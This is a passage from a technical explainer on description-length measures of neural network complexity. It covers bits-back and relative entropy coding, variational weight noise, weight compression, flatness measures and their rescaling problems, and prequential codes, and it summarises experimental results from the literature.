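The total length has a better defence. The minimum, −log p(D), is also the length of the Bayesian mixture code, which doesn't require sending weights or getting bits back. Any Q other than the posterior gives a larger L(Q). A sender with unlimited computing power could therefore always send the labels alone in at most L(Q) bits, apart from rounding. This defends only the total, because the mixture code has no separate part for the weights and so can't be used to judge whether KL(Q‖P) is a fair description length for a network.

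### One network or a distribution over networks?

Hinton and van Camp describe the bits-back figure as the number of bits needed to communicate "the posterior distribution of a weight". The receiver does get that distribution, but computes it from the labels. The sender puts one draw from it into the message, and that draw takes 21.5 bits in the example. The bits-back figure of 2.8 bits applies only if it doesn't matter which draw the receiver gets.

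Describing one exact network requires shrinking Q to a point, and the number of bits needed grows without limit as the required precision increases. Graves finds that the constant this adds is usually so large that the network can't compress its training data. Yet to make predictions on new data, Graves turns off the noise and uses the most probable weights because this works well in practice. The bits-back description length applies to a random network drawn from Q, not to this one.

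In *Minimal Random Code Learning*, Havasi, Peharz and Hernández-Lobato (2018) also object that the receiver recovers the random bits by repeating the training, so the sender has to transmit the training labels as well as the weights. Someone who wants to store a network without its training data therefore can't deduct those bits from the code length. They also found that earlier compression methods inspired by bits-back had ended up encoding a single fixed set of weights with an ordinary code.

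### Sending one sampled network without a refund

Havasi and colleagues replace the refund with shared random numbers. Sender and receiver use the same random number generator and seed, so both can produce the same list of weight vectors drawn from the prior P. The sender calculates the ratio Q(w)/P(w) for each of the first K vectors, where K is e raised to the power KL(Q‖P) in nats. The sender then picks one of these vectors at random, with probabilities proportional to the ratios, and sends its position on the list. A position among K takes ln K nats to send, which is exactly KL(Q‖P). The receiver runs the generator up to that position to recover the weights.

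With this protocol, the receiver needs no second message, labels or learning program. The bits-back figure becomes the actual length of a message that delivers one network drawn approximately from Q. The draw is approximate because the sender chooses from a finite list. The paper's guarantee requires somewhat more than K vectors, although K were enough in the experiments. Havasi and colleagues also show that no method can achieve a shorter average message length than KL(Q‖P) if the posteriors for all possible data sets average to the prior.

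A hundred weights at 2.8 bits each take about 280 bits in total, so the list would need about 2²⁸⁰ vectors, too many to search. Havasi and colleagues therefore split the weights at random into small blocks. A block of 16 bits, enough for five or six such weights, needs a list of only 65,536 vectors. After fixing one block, they train the remaining weights a little more so that these can compensate for an unlucky choice.

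They tested the method on two image classifiers that were standard at the time, LeNet-5 for handwritten digits and VGG-16 for small colour photographs:

| Version | LeNet-5: size | LeNet-5: test error | VGG-16: size | VGG-16: test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 1,720 kB | 0.7% | 60 MB | 6.5% |
| Bayesian Compression, an earlier method | 2.3 kB | 1.0% | 525 kB | 9.2% |
| Random code, lowest error | 3.03 kB | 0.69% | 384 kB | 6.57% |
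| Random code, smallest size | 1.52 kB | 0.96% | 135 kB | 10.0% |

The digit classifier kept its accuracy when compressed to less than a five-hundredth of its original size. Bits-back accounts for only part of this reduction. Havasi and colleagues also forced random groups of weights in the largest layers to be equal, which typically improved compression by a factor of about 1.5.

Researchers now call this kind of method relative entropy coding. In *Data Compression with Stochastic Codes*, Flamich and Gündüz (2026) report that the general algorithms are still impractically slow compared with rounding, although there are fast algorithms for some distributions.

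*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to training data instead of weights. Sender and receiver start with identical copies of an untrained model, the student. At each step, both can generate the same list of possible training batches from the student's own predictions. The sender also has a better model, the teacher, which usually learns from real data. The sender picks a batch from the list so that the choice follows the teacher's distribution, then sends the batch's position in the list, which takes about KL(teacher‖student) bits. Both copies of the student then train on that batch. Together, the positions describe the final student.

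The code uses no prior or posterior over weights, so its length doesn't depend directly on the number of weights. For language models trained on an amount of text proportional to their size, the length was around one bit per weight. Larger models also needed fewer bits than smaller ones to reach the same loss. A code that uses a fixed number of bits per weight can't show this, because its length grows in proportion to model size.

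The method has limits. It describes the student, so describing a network trained in the ordinary way requires first training a student to imitate it. It also counts everything the student was taught, including what it later forgot. Qiu and colleagues don't send models this way, because the time to encode a batch grows exponentially with the divergence. Instead, they draw the batches directly from the teacher and add up the divergences, which takes about 2.3 times the computation of ordinary training.

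### What the price leaves out

These lengths all assume that the sender and receiver already share some information, most importantly the prior. Increasing the prior's standard deviation from 1 to 10 lengthens the description of the example weight from 2.8 bits to 5.9, although the weight and its noise are the same. A badly chosen prior can therefore make any network look complicated.

To avoid this, Hinton and van Camp adjust the mean and variance of the prior during training to fit the weights. "This is a funny kind of prior!" they admit, since a prior is supposed to be fixed before anyone sees the data. They ignore the bits needed to send the mean and variance to the receiver, which is harmless because the two numbers take only 64 bits in a common computer format. Ignoring those bits would defeat the method if every weight had its own adjustable prior. Training would make each prior equal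 to the posterior, the calculated description length of the weights would fall to zero, and the priors would hold all the information that the network had learned.

The bits-back message length leaves out the bits needed to send the prior and the software, meaning the network's architecture and the learning program. Graves warns that if either contains much information about the training data, a short message is no longer a reason to expect good predictions. He advises keeping both very small compared with the data and, in particular, using a prior with few parameters. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) includes the length of the prior's parameters in the total. The sender first transmits them with a code agreed in advance, then proceeds as in bits-back.

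The architecture is harder to account for. Urdshals and colleagues observe that a shared architecture is an implicit prior over functions, because it lets some functions be described in fewer bits than others. Picking one architecture from an agreed list of a thousand takes only 10 bits. But researchers often settle on a design after years of experiments on the same few data sets, without agreeing on a list beforehand, so there is no clear way to count the bits.

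The other omissions are smaller. The learning program has a fixed length, which matters less as the data set grows, and Minimal Random Code Learning doesn't need it for decoding. A shared random seed takes 32 or 64 bits, which the thesis *Data Compression with Relative Entropy Coding* (2025) leaves out as negligible next to messages of many kilobytes. If two networks have the same architecture, prior and learning program, all these omissions leave out the same number of bits for each, so the difference between their code lengths is unaffected. If the architectures differ, that difference may partly reflect information that went into the designs.

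## What happened when networks were trained to minimise this price?

Hinton and van Camp tried their method on a single task in 1993. Training requires the expected error of a network with noisy weights, which they could calculate exactly only for a network with one layer of hidden units and an output that adds up its inputs. The total input to each hidden unit then follows a Gaussian distribution with a known mean and variance. They precomputed a 300-by-300 table that converts these into the mean and variance of the unit's output. The expected squared error is the squared error of the network's average output plus the variance that the noise adds.

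### Predicting peptides from 105 examples

The task was to predict how effective a peptide molecule is from 128 numbers describing it. Hinton and van Camp trained on only 105 molecules and tested on 420, because limiting the information in the weights should help most when data are scarce. The network had four hidden units and 521 weights, about five per training example.

They coded the weights with an adaptive mixture of five Gaussians, as Nowlan and Hinton had done for weights without noise. A weight's exact price under a mixture is hard to calculate, so they minimised an upper bound,

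−log Σ πᵢ e^(−Gᵢ),

where Gᵢ is the weight's price under the i-th Gaussian and πᵢ is that Gaussian's share of the mixture.

When the researchers counted the full weight cost from the start, training failed. All the weights quickly became equal and negative, and the network predicted the average of the training values for every molecule. To avoid this, they multiplied the weight cost by a coefficient that began at 0.05 and rose in steps to 1. They trained the network five times from different random weights and reported the run with the lowest total description length. In that run, the weights formed three fairly sharp clusters.

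The table gives the squared error on the test molecules, divided by the error from always guessing their average. A value of 1 means the predictions are no better than guessing the average.

| Method | Relative test error |
|---|---|
| Network, no penalty | 0.967 |
| Network, weight decay tuned on part of the training data | 0.317 |
| Network, weight decay raised gradually and tuned on the test data | 0.291 |
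| Linear regression, no penalty | 35.6 |
| Linear regression, penalty tuned on the test data | 0.291 |
| Network, noisy weights and bits-back weight cost | 0.286 |

The fair comparison is between 0.286 and 0.317, since neither method used the test data. The bits-back method also had no penalty strength to tune. But this was one task with one small training set, and a penalised linear regression did almost as well, though it used the test data. Hinton and van Camp called the results preliminary and claimed only that their method was slightly better than weight decay on at least one task.

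### The shortest message came from a useless network

The failed solution, with equal weights and an error of about 1, had the lowest total description length, lower than that of the network with an error of 0.286. Hinton and van Camp called this "a serious embarrassment" for the MDL principle or for their way of describing the weights.

Their formulas show how this could happen. If all the weights have the same posterior, one Gaussian in the adaptive prior can match it exactly, and describing the weights takes almost no bits. A useful network needs more bits for its weights and has to make up for them with shorter corrections, but 105 labels leave little room for that. With their code for errors, cutting the relative error on the training set from 1 to e saves (105/2)·ln(1/e) nats. An error of 0.286 would save 95 bits, or 0.18 bits for each of the 521 weights. They don't report the training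 error, which was probably lower, but even an error of 0.1 would save only a third of a bit per weight.

There are good reasons to think the code was at fault. A saving of 95 bits is far too large to be luck, and the test results confirm that the pattern was real. With a code that described the pattern in 60 bits, the useful network would have had the shorter total description. The weights' description is also longer than necessary if their noise should be correlated, and David MacKay had found significant correlations around the solutions found by ordinary training. Hinton and van Camp expected training that included the weights' description length to push the noise towards independence, but they were still running simulations to check.

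The poor choice of code is only a partial defence of the principle, because a better code counts only if someone proposes it before seeing the data, and nobody had. The good result also depended on training not reaching the minimum. Raising the coefficient gradually led to a solution with a longer description but much better predictions. The experiment therefore supports using the weight cost as a penalty during training, where it can improve a network, but counts against choosing whichever network has the shortest total code.

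### Sampling instead of exact integrals

The method saw little use over the next eighteen years. Graves put this down to the integrals, which people could solve only for very simple networks, and in 2011 replaced them with sampling. For each training example, the program draws a set of weights from the posterior, runs the network with them, and uses the ordinary training algorithm to find g, the slope of that example's loss with respect to each weight. For a weight with posterior mean μ and variance σ², and a prior with mean μp and variance σp², the slopes of the total description length are approximately

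- for the mean: (μ − μp)/σp² + Σ g
- for the variance: ½(1/σp² − 1/σ²) + ½ Σ g²

where the sums run over the training examples. The first line is the usual slope plus a pull towards the centre of the prior. Setting the second to zero gives the earlier formula for the best noise, with Σ g² in place of n·h. One sample per example was usually enough. After each update, the program reset the prior to the mean and variance that best fitted the current posteriors.

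Graves tested this on TIMIT, a collection of recorded sentences with transcriptions into phonemes, the basic sounds of speech. The network had 139,536 weights and 3,696 training sentences. The error is the number of corrections needed per 100 phonemes on 192 test sentences, and the last column compares the code length of the training labels, weights included, with a code that gives all 39 phonemes equal probability:

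| Training method | Phoneme error | Code length relative to uniform code |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood (no penalty) | 27.1 | – |
| Weight decay, fixed prior | 27.4 | – |
| Weight decay, adaptive prior | 35.1 | – |
| Fixed noise, no weight cost | 25.4 | – |
| Fixed noise, adaptive prior | 24.7 | 0.542 |
| Learned noise, adaptive prior | 23.8 | 0.286 |

The uniform code takes about 5.3 bits per phoneme, so the network with learned noise needed about 1.5. This is an easy benchmark, because some phonemes are much more common than others. Still, the network had more than paid for its weights, which together took about 74,000 bits, or 0.53 bits each. (That 0.286 also appeared in the peptide experiment is a coincidence.)

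Adapting the prior helped the networks with noisy weights but badly hurt the one with exact weights, whose prior became far too narrow. This is probably because shrinking exact weights and their prior together keeps reducing the penalty. With learned noise, this doesn't reduce the penalty, which depends on the ratio of the prior's width to the posterior's.

Learned noise also removed the need for early stopping (ending training when the error on held-back data starts to rise). The network could therefore train on the roughly 5 per cent of sentences that most of the other networks had to hold back, which gave it a small advantage. It needed 384 passes through the data, compared with 44 for maximum likelihood.

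### Removing weights that cost almost nothing

The posterior also shows which weights the network can do without. Setting a weight to zero should do little harm if zero is a fairly probable value for it. Graves therefore removed every weight whose posterior density at zero, divided by the density at its peak, exceeded a threshold γ. For a Gaussian posterior, this means removing weights with

|μ|/σ < λ, where λ = √(−2 ln γ).

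The suggested safe limit is λ ≈ 0.83, the point at which zero becomes less probable than a typical draw from the posterior. These are the results for the speech network, with the total weight cost worked out from the average:

| λ | Weights left | Error before retraining | Error after retraining | Bits per remaining weight | Total, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 139,536 (100%) | 23.8 | 23.8 | 0.53 | 74,000 |
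| 0.1 | 52,984 (38%) | 23.9 | 23.3 | 1.40 | 74,000 |
| 0.5 | 31,120 (22%) | 24.0 | 23.3 | 2.21 | 69,000 |
| 1 | 22,806 (16%) | 24.5 | 24.1 | 3.19 | 73,000 |
| 2 | 16,029 (11%) | 28.0 | 24.5 | 3.55 | 57,000 |

At λ = 0.5, the network lost more than three quarters of its weights and made slightly fewer errors after retraining. The total description length of the weights hardly changed, so the missing weights had held almost no information.

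Pruning saves memory and computation, but it doesn't necessarily shorten the description. The receiver has to know which weights are missing, and Graves left the bits for this out of the count because they don't affect training. At λ = 0.5, a plain list of the surviving positions would take about 107,000 bits, more than the surviving weights take. Bits-back coding needs no such list for the full network, where unneeded weights add no bits to the description.

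### A fixed prior works better

In *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015), Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues removed the approximation in Graves's formula for the variance. Their method, Bayes by Backprop, writes each sampled weight as μ + σε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise, and differentiates the loss directly with respect to μ and σ. It also works with priors for which the KL divergence has no closed form.

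The choice of prior mattered a great deal. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a network with 2.4 million weights had a test error of 1.88 per cent after ordinary training. Bayes by Backprop with a single Gaussian prior did worse, at 2.04 per cent. Using a mixture of a wide and a narrow Gaussian, both centred on zero, reduced the error to 1.32 per cent. Dropout, a simpler method that switches off random units during training, did about as well, at 1.36 per cent.

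Blundell and colleagues kept the prior fixed during training because adapting it gave worse results. A prior has few parameters, so it quickly fits the network's poor initial weights, and moving away from them then increases the penalty. They also pruned weights by |μ|/σ. In the network they used for this test, removing 75 per cent of the weights left the error at 1.24 per cent, and removing 95 per cent raised it only to 1.29 per cent. They report that Graves had pruned at most 11 per cent of the weights, but in Graves's table that figure is the share of weights left.

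### From a penalty to a storage method

By 2017, the main interest had moved from better predictions to smaller files. Ullrich, Meeds and Welling (2017), in *Soft Weight-Sharing for Neural Network Compression*, returned to Nowlan and Hinton's Gaussian mixtures. They retrained an already trained network with a mixture of 17 Gaussians as the prior, one of them fixed at zero with 99.9 per cent of the probability. Most weights gathered tightly around a few centres. They then replaced each weight with its centre, so the file needed only the list of centres and a short index for each weight.

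The method used by Ullrich and colleagues made one digit classifier 162 times smaller, while its error rose from 0.88 to 0.97 per cent. A more modern image network with 2.7 million weights became 45 times smaller, but its error rose from 6.5 to 8.5 per cent. The method was too slow for a network with 138 million weights. Ullrich and colleagues also multiplied the weights' description length by 0.005 and used weights without noise, so they didn't test the full description length.

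In *Bayesian Compression for Deep Learning*, Louizos, Ullrich and Welling (2017) set the precision of each layer from the average posterior variance of its weights, keeping only the binary digits that were still meaningful with that much noise. Their priors also tied together the weights of each unit, so training could remove whole units. In the photograph classifier VGG, some layers needed only 5 bits per weight instead of 32. Factorised posteriors tend to be too narrow, so even these figures may be higher than necessary.

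With both steps, VGG became 59 times smaller and its error rose from 8.4 to 9.0 per cent. Havasi and colleagues later compared their random codes with an even smaller version, which stored the weights as indexes to 32 shared values, so the posterior no longer determined its final precision. Like Hinton and van Camp, Louizos and colleagues had to phase in the weight cost to avoid bad solutions. For VGG they also started from a network already trained in the ordinary way, because starting from random weights made it 1 to 2 percentage points less accurate.

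### Where this work stood in 2025 and 2026

Learned weight noise is now practical for language models with billions of weights. *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (Cong, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) used IVON, a training algorithm that learns a mean and a variance for each weight and takes about as much computation as ordinary training. IVON trained a small set of weights added to a three-billion-weight model to adapt it to commonsense questions. Average accuracy rose from 79.5 to 80.8 per cent, and the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy shrank from 18.7 to 13.3 percentage points. Another method, based on Bayes by Backprop, reached 80.1 per cent accuracy with a smaller gap of 10.9 points.

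IVON minimises the average loss plus the description length of the weights divided by a number λ (unrelated to Graves's pruning threshold). If λ equals the number of training examples, this is the total description length divided by that number, so the description length of the weights counts in full. In practice λ is often much larger. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych, 2026) describes a value of one billion as common. With 17,000 training examples, each weight's description length would then count for about one sixty-thousandth of its full value, so a network trained this way has not been selected for a short description.

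Venkatkrishna and colleagues instead use the noise to make their models' attempts at mathematics problems more varied as the models learn by trial and error. They do this by drawing several sets of weights. Compared with a standard method, the average score on six tests rose from 43.0 to 44.0 per cent for one model and from 45.4 to 46.9 for another.

The storage methods are now mostly applied after training. *BayesQ* (2025) fits a Gaussian posterior to a finished network and gives more bits to the blocks of weights where extra bits reduce the expected loss most. *LegoLM* (2026) found that sharing a small set of values across a whole language model fails, partly because a few weights are too extreme for any short list to cover. Storing the most extreme 1 per cent of weights separately made the method usable.

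Some researchers still train on the full description length. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, this way to tell whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. The prior was again an adaptive Gaussian mixture. Starting from random weights, the network fitted all its training strings, but its weights took 2.8 million bits to describe and it got only 60 per cent of longer strings right. The researchers also built a solution by hand, converting a short program into weights. Those weights took 870 bits to describe, and the network got every longer string right.

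In the peptide experiment, the network with the shortest code was useless. Here the objective strongly favoured the network that worked, but training couldn't find it. In a simpler network with the same problem, the adaptive prior had collapsed into a single broad peak, while the hand-built solution had several narrow ones.

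## Is a network simpler when its loss changes little around its weights?

So far, the number of bits needed to describe the weights has always depended on a prior over weights, and a badly chosen prior has spoiled several of the experiments. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber tried to avoid choosing a prior in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (1994). They judged a network's simplicity by how far its weights can move before its errors grow. They defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weights that give a similar small error. The sender can state weights in such a region roughly, but needs many digits for weights at a sharp minimum.

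### From a box to a number of bits

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber set a limit for the training error. Around any weights that meet it, they imagine a box with one edge for each weight. They make the edges as long as possible while keeping the error within the limit everywhere in the box.

Suppose sender and receiver agree that each of the W weights lies in a range of width R. About R^W / V boxes of volume V fit into that space, so naming one takes

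W·log₂ R − log₂ V bits.

If two weights each have a range of 16 and the box edges are 0.5 and 4, there are 128 boxes, and specifying one takes 7 bits. Doubling either edge saves one bit. The first term is the same for all networks with W weights, so Hochreiter and Schmidhuber drop it and look for weights with a small error and a large log-volume.

They estimate the lengths of the box's edges from the slopes of the network's outputs, under two conditions: moving all the weights to the boundary of the box may change the outputs only by a small fixed amount, and every weight must contribute equally to that change. In a network with one output, the length of each edge is then inversely proportional to the slope of the output with respect to that weight. Training on this estimate requires second derivatives, but an efficient method keeps the amount of computation close to that of ordinary training.

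Halving a slope saves one bit whether the slope was large or small. The search therefore keeps reducing the slopes for weights that already matter little, and whole units can drop out of the network.

In the first test, networks learned from 200 noisy points to classify whether a point's horizontal coordinate was positive. Because of the noise, even the best possible rule gets 9.27 per cent of new points wrong. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber trained ten pairs of networks, each pair from the same starting weights, and tested them on 120,000 points. The average error rate was 1.22 percentage points above the best rule's with ordinary training and 0.08 points above it with flat minimum search. Flat minimum search left one hidden unit working and cut off the irrelevant vertical coordinate.

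They also predicted movements of the German share index DAX, using 24 to 320 training examples. Their best result was 63 per cent better than that of the strongest of three alternatives: ordinary training, weight decay and a pruning method. This is weaker evidence than the ten pairs, because it is the most favourable of several comparisons and the test sets had at most 100 examples.

### A prior over functions

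In the first test, the surviving hidden unit had a weight of 30 or −30. Under a Gaussian prior with standard deviation 1, the size of that weight would add 450 nats, or about 650 bits, to the description length. The box method adds nothing for size. A large weight can even make the box bigger, because it pushes a sigmoid unit into the range where its output levels off and small changes to the weights hardly affect it.

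Hochreiter and Schmidhuber thought the weakness of Hinton and van Camp's method was that it required choosing a prior over weights. By 1997 they described their own assumption as a prior over the functions a network computes. This prior favours functions whose outputs barely change when the weights change, and the architecture and training set determine which functions these are.

But a code for boxes still implies a prior over weights. The formula above treats all values within the range R as equally likely, and dropping the first term hides this assumption without removing it. Flat minimum search keeps the curvature term of the Wallace–Freeman criterion and drops the prior term, while weight decay does the opposite.

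### The same function with a box 2⁹⁰ times larger

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) raised the strongest objection in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. Their argument concerns networks with rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number a multiplies its output by a, so if all the weights in one layer are multiplied by a and those in the next layer are divided by a, the network still computes exactly the same function.

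Take a network with ten inputs, ten hidden ReLUs and one output, leaving out constant terms. The first layer has 100 weights and the second has 10. With a = 2, a hundred edges of the box double and ten halve, so the volume grows by a factor of

2¹⁰⁰ / 2¹⁰ = 2⁹⁰.

By the log-volume measure, the network now takes 90 fewer bits to describe, although its predictions are identical. With a = 4, the apparent reduction is 180 bits, and it keeps growing as a increases.

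Measuring the whole connected region instead of a box doesn't help. Dinh and colleagues prove that in such a network this region has infinite volume around every minimum where neither layer is all zeros, so all of these minima are equally flat by this measure. Measures based on curvature fail too. Doubling the first layer's weights and halving the second's divides the first layer's curvature by four and multiplies the second's by four, so a suitable scaling factor a can make the largest curvature arbitrarily large. The objection is to treating flatness as a general measure of simplicity. It doesn't undermine the results of the 1994 experiments, which used sigmoid units that don't have this exact symmetry.

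If the agreed range is wide enough for the doubled weights, the second message is 90 bits shorter and delivers the same function. The first message was therefore longer than necessary, and a description length for the function should use whichever set of equivalent weights gives the shortest message. With a finite range, the doubling has to stop when some weight reaches the edge. If the formula leaves out the range, the doubling can go on forever, so no set gives the shortest message.

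### Charging for the size of the weights

The bits-back price does have a cheapest set. Suppose that the prior for every weight has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that each weight's squared mean plus its variance comes to 0.25, so a typical weight is about 0.5 in size. If the noise grows and shrinks along with the weights, the noisy network makes the same errors as before, and only the weight cost changes. The narrower or wider noise changes it by −90·ln a nats, and the size of the weights by

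12.5(a² − 1) + 1.25(1/a² − 1) nats.

In bits, the changes are:

| a | From the width of the noise | From the size of the weights | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | +90 | −8.1 | +81.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −90 | +52.7 | −37.3 |
| 4 | −180 | +268.8 | +88.8 |

The description is shortest near a = 1.9, where rescaling saves about 38 bits. Equivalent networks can therefore have different description lengths, but rescaling can't shorten the description indefinitely. Training that includes the full description length of the weights also pushes them towards the scale that minimizes it. The rescaling objection therefore doesn't rule out using a description length to measure simplicity, although the result still depends on the prior.

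A second reply is that the KL divergence doesn't change when the prior and posterior are transformed together, because both densities change by the same factor and the divergence depends only on their ratio. Dinh and colleagues make this point themselves. They suspect the problem arose when people applied an argument about KL divergence to flatness, which lacks this property.

The second reply fully handles a change of units. Measuring weights in units half as large doubles all the numbers but leaves the code length the same. Rescaling a network is different, because its weights change while the agreed prior stays fixed. The sender could make the code length equal for both networks by giving each layer a separate prior and transmitting its width, which takes about 32 bits per layer. The widths then double or halve with the weights. This is also a valid description length, as long as the total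 includes the bits for the widths.

### Measuring flatness relative to the weights

The most common reply in practice is to measure how far a weight can move as a fraction of its size. If a weight of 0.5 can move by 0.01, then doubling it gives a weight of 1 that can move by 0.02. Each distance is 2 per cent of the weight, so rescaling doesn't change this measure.

It can be turned into a code, much like writing numbers to a fixed number of significant figures. The prior density has to be proportional to 1/|w|. This density has an infinite total over all possible sizes, which Kraft's inequality rules out, so the sender and receiver must agree on a smallest and a largest size. For sizes between 2⁻²⁰ and 2²⁰, a weight w that can move by Δ in either direction takes about log₂(|w|/Δ) + 4.8 bits, or 10.4 bits in the example. Rescaling doesn't change the total code length until a weight leaves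 the agreed range.

The relative measures that researchers use aren't code lengths of this kind. Adaptive sharpness is the largest rise in the loss when the weights move within a neighbourhood scaled to their sizes. Relative flatness, which is higher for sharper minima despite its name, combines the curvature of one layer with the products of its weights. Each measure is a single number that doesn't count how many weights need precision. A network with one sensitive weight can have the same adaptive sharpness as a network with a million sensitive weights, although the second takes far more bits to describe. These measures may restore a correlation with test error, but they don't support the argument that flat networks have short descriptions.

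Flatness measures can also fail under other symmetries. Most classifiers turn class scores into probabilities with softmax, which depends only on the differences between scores. Adding the same set of numbers to every class's final-layer weights therefore leaves the predictions unchanged. Opazo (2026) shows in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* that exact relative flatness doesn't change under this shift, but a simpler upper bound used in recent work can grow without limit. The standard convention of setting one class's weights to zero doubles the bound on average, compared with weights that average to zero across the classes. Opazo fixes the bound by subtracting the average across classes from each class's weights before computing it. Under a Gaussian prior centred on zero, this version of the weights also takes the fewest bits to send.

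### Does flatness predict test error?

Even if sharpness isn't a description length, it could still predict how well a network will do on new data, and early studies suggested that it did. According to *Rényi Sharpness* (2025), work from 2016 showed that the test performance of networks trained on large batches of examples correlates with the sharpness of their minima. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) reports that Jiang and colleagues tested more than 40 complexity measures in 2019 and found that sharpness measures were the best predictors of test performance.

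By 2023, the link between flatness and performance on new data was less clear. According to *Flatness and Generalization* (2026), Andriushchenko and colleagues found a high correlation only for specific combinations of architecture and data set. In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) studied ReLU networks with two layers. In some cases, they proved that flat solutions do well on new data. In others, some of the flattest solutions do badly, and algorithms designed to find flat solutions fail. In a third group, some of the flattest solutions also do badly but the algorithms still succeed, so something other than flatness must explain their success.

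In *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*, Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 image classifier 64 times with each of several training algorithms and compared sharpness with the gap between training and validation accuracy. With a fixed step size, the correlation within each algorithm was between 0.45 and 0.69 for adaptive sharpness and between 0.27 and 0.49 for the largest curvature. The highest correlation, 0.69, accounts for less than half of the variation in the gap.

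Sharpness predicted the accuracy gap poorly across algorithms. One version of the recent algorithm Muon had less than half the adaptive sharpness of the older Adam, but its accuracy gap was 7 points, compared with Adam's 4. When the step size shrank during training, all the algorithms became more accurate and the correlation within each disappeared. The gaps then varied by only a few tenths of a point between runs, which left little variation to predict.

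Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found that common ways of improving a network often make it sharper. They trained the image network ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using the same ten sets of starting weights for every method. One method was sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which is designed to keep the loss low throughout a small neighbourhood of the weights. Another was augmentation, which randomly rotates and crops the training pictures.

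| Training method | Test accuracy | Accuracy gap, points | Relative flatness (higher is sharper) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.0% | 28.1 | 35 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 27.9 | 60 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 20.6 | 75 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 80.2% | 19.8 | 89 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 10.4 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 6.9 | 4,971 |

The flattest network was the least accurate, and the sharpest was the most accurate. Rescaling can't explain this, because it doesn't change relative flatness. Differences in confidence may explain part of it. The baseline classified nearly all its training pictures correctly, and by Opazo's formula relative flatness falls towards zero as the probabilities a network assigns to its answers approach one. The pattern also has exceptions. On TinyImageNet, a harder set of pictures, SAM alone raised accuracy from 50.3 to 53.7 per cent and made the network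 slightly flatter on two measures.

Mason-Williams and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which the two classes of points formed concentric circles. As they moved the circles closer together, the networks became sharper, although they all still classified every test point correctly. This is what we would expect from MDL, because a boundary that has to fit into a narrower space takes more digits to state. The extra bits are worth sending if they are needed to fit the data. A sharp minimum is therefore weak evidence of overfitting unless the networks being compared fit the same data equally well.

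Shoham and Mor-Yosef (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, propose a "soft rank" of the curvature matrix, which roughly counts the directions with substantial curvature instead of measuring the steepest one. They show that, for large samples, it captures the expected gap between training and test loss when the network's confidence matches its accuracy and certain errors are uncorrelated. Counting directions is closer to a description length, because the (k/2)·log n formula also depends mainly on how many parameters the data determine. But trying many measures and keeping the one with the best correlation is like designing a code after seeing the data, so the chosen measure needs testing on networks that weren't used to choose it.

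### More data can make the better solution sharper

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) compares networks trained on different amounts of data. It estimates the volume around each solution by moving the weights in 500 random directions, scaled to the size of the weights in each layer, until the training loss reaches a set limit. These estimates are rough in spaces with so many dimensions, but on image tasks the differences in volume were much larger than the variation between runs.

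On MNIST, a network trained on 60 handwritten digits classified 67.5 per cent of the test digits correctly, and one trained on all 60,000 reached 97.7 per cent. Both fitted the 60 digits, but the network trained on all 60,000 had a much smaller volume of nearby weights over which the loss on those 60 digits changed little.

This refutes the idea that the flatter of two solutions always predicts better, but it fits the MDL account of precision. The labels of 60 digits take only about 200 bits to send without a model, so they can't justify the precision that 60,000 labels can. The better network also contains information from 59,940 other digits, which isn't available to someone who has only the first 60. When Fan and colleagues kept the data fixed and changed the training method, flatter solutions tended to do better. SAM and small batches both increased volume and test accuracy. Adding wrongly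 labelled examples to the training set reduced the volume more than adding correct ones, which suggests that most sharp solutions are bad.

Fan and colleagues' experiment on arithmetic modulo 97 is harder to reconcile with flatness as a measure of simplicity. When they extended training from 500 to 5,000 passes through the data, the training loss hardly changed, but test accuracy rose dramatically and the volume shrank steadily. The data were the same throughout, so extra examples can't explain the sharper solution. They cite compression experiments by DeMoss and colleagues indicating that networks become simpler during this kind of delayed improvement. When the volume is small, the sender can't round each weight coarsely on its own, but the weights can still have a short code if they follow a regular pattern.

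## Do large networks compress their training data once the weights are paid for?

Codes that send each weight separately miss patterns that many weights share, so they can make a simple network look complicated. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) instead used a prequential code, which sends only the labels, and the receiver gets the weights by training. They measured how much networks could compress the labels of two standard image datasets and compared the results with those from codes that send weights, including Hinton and van Camp's variational code.

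### Sending the labels while the network learns

Sender and receiver start with the same pictures, untrained network, training program and random seed. They also agree when to retrain. The labels then travel in blocks:

1. The sender transmits the first few labels with a uniform code, which takes log₂ K bits per label when there are K classes.
2. Sender and receiver each train the network on all the labels transmitted so far. Their two networks come out identical.
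3. The sender encodes the next block of labels with the probabilities that this network gives them, and the receiver decodes the block with the other copy.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until no labels are left.

If they retrain after t₁, t₂ and so on, and the last label is number t_S = n, the prequential code length is

t₁ · log₂ K + Σₛ −log₂ p(labels tₛ + 1 to tₛ₊₁ given their pictures and θₛ),

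where θₛ stands for the weights learned from the first tₛ labels and the sum runs from s = 1 to S − 1.

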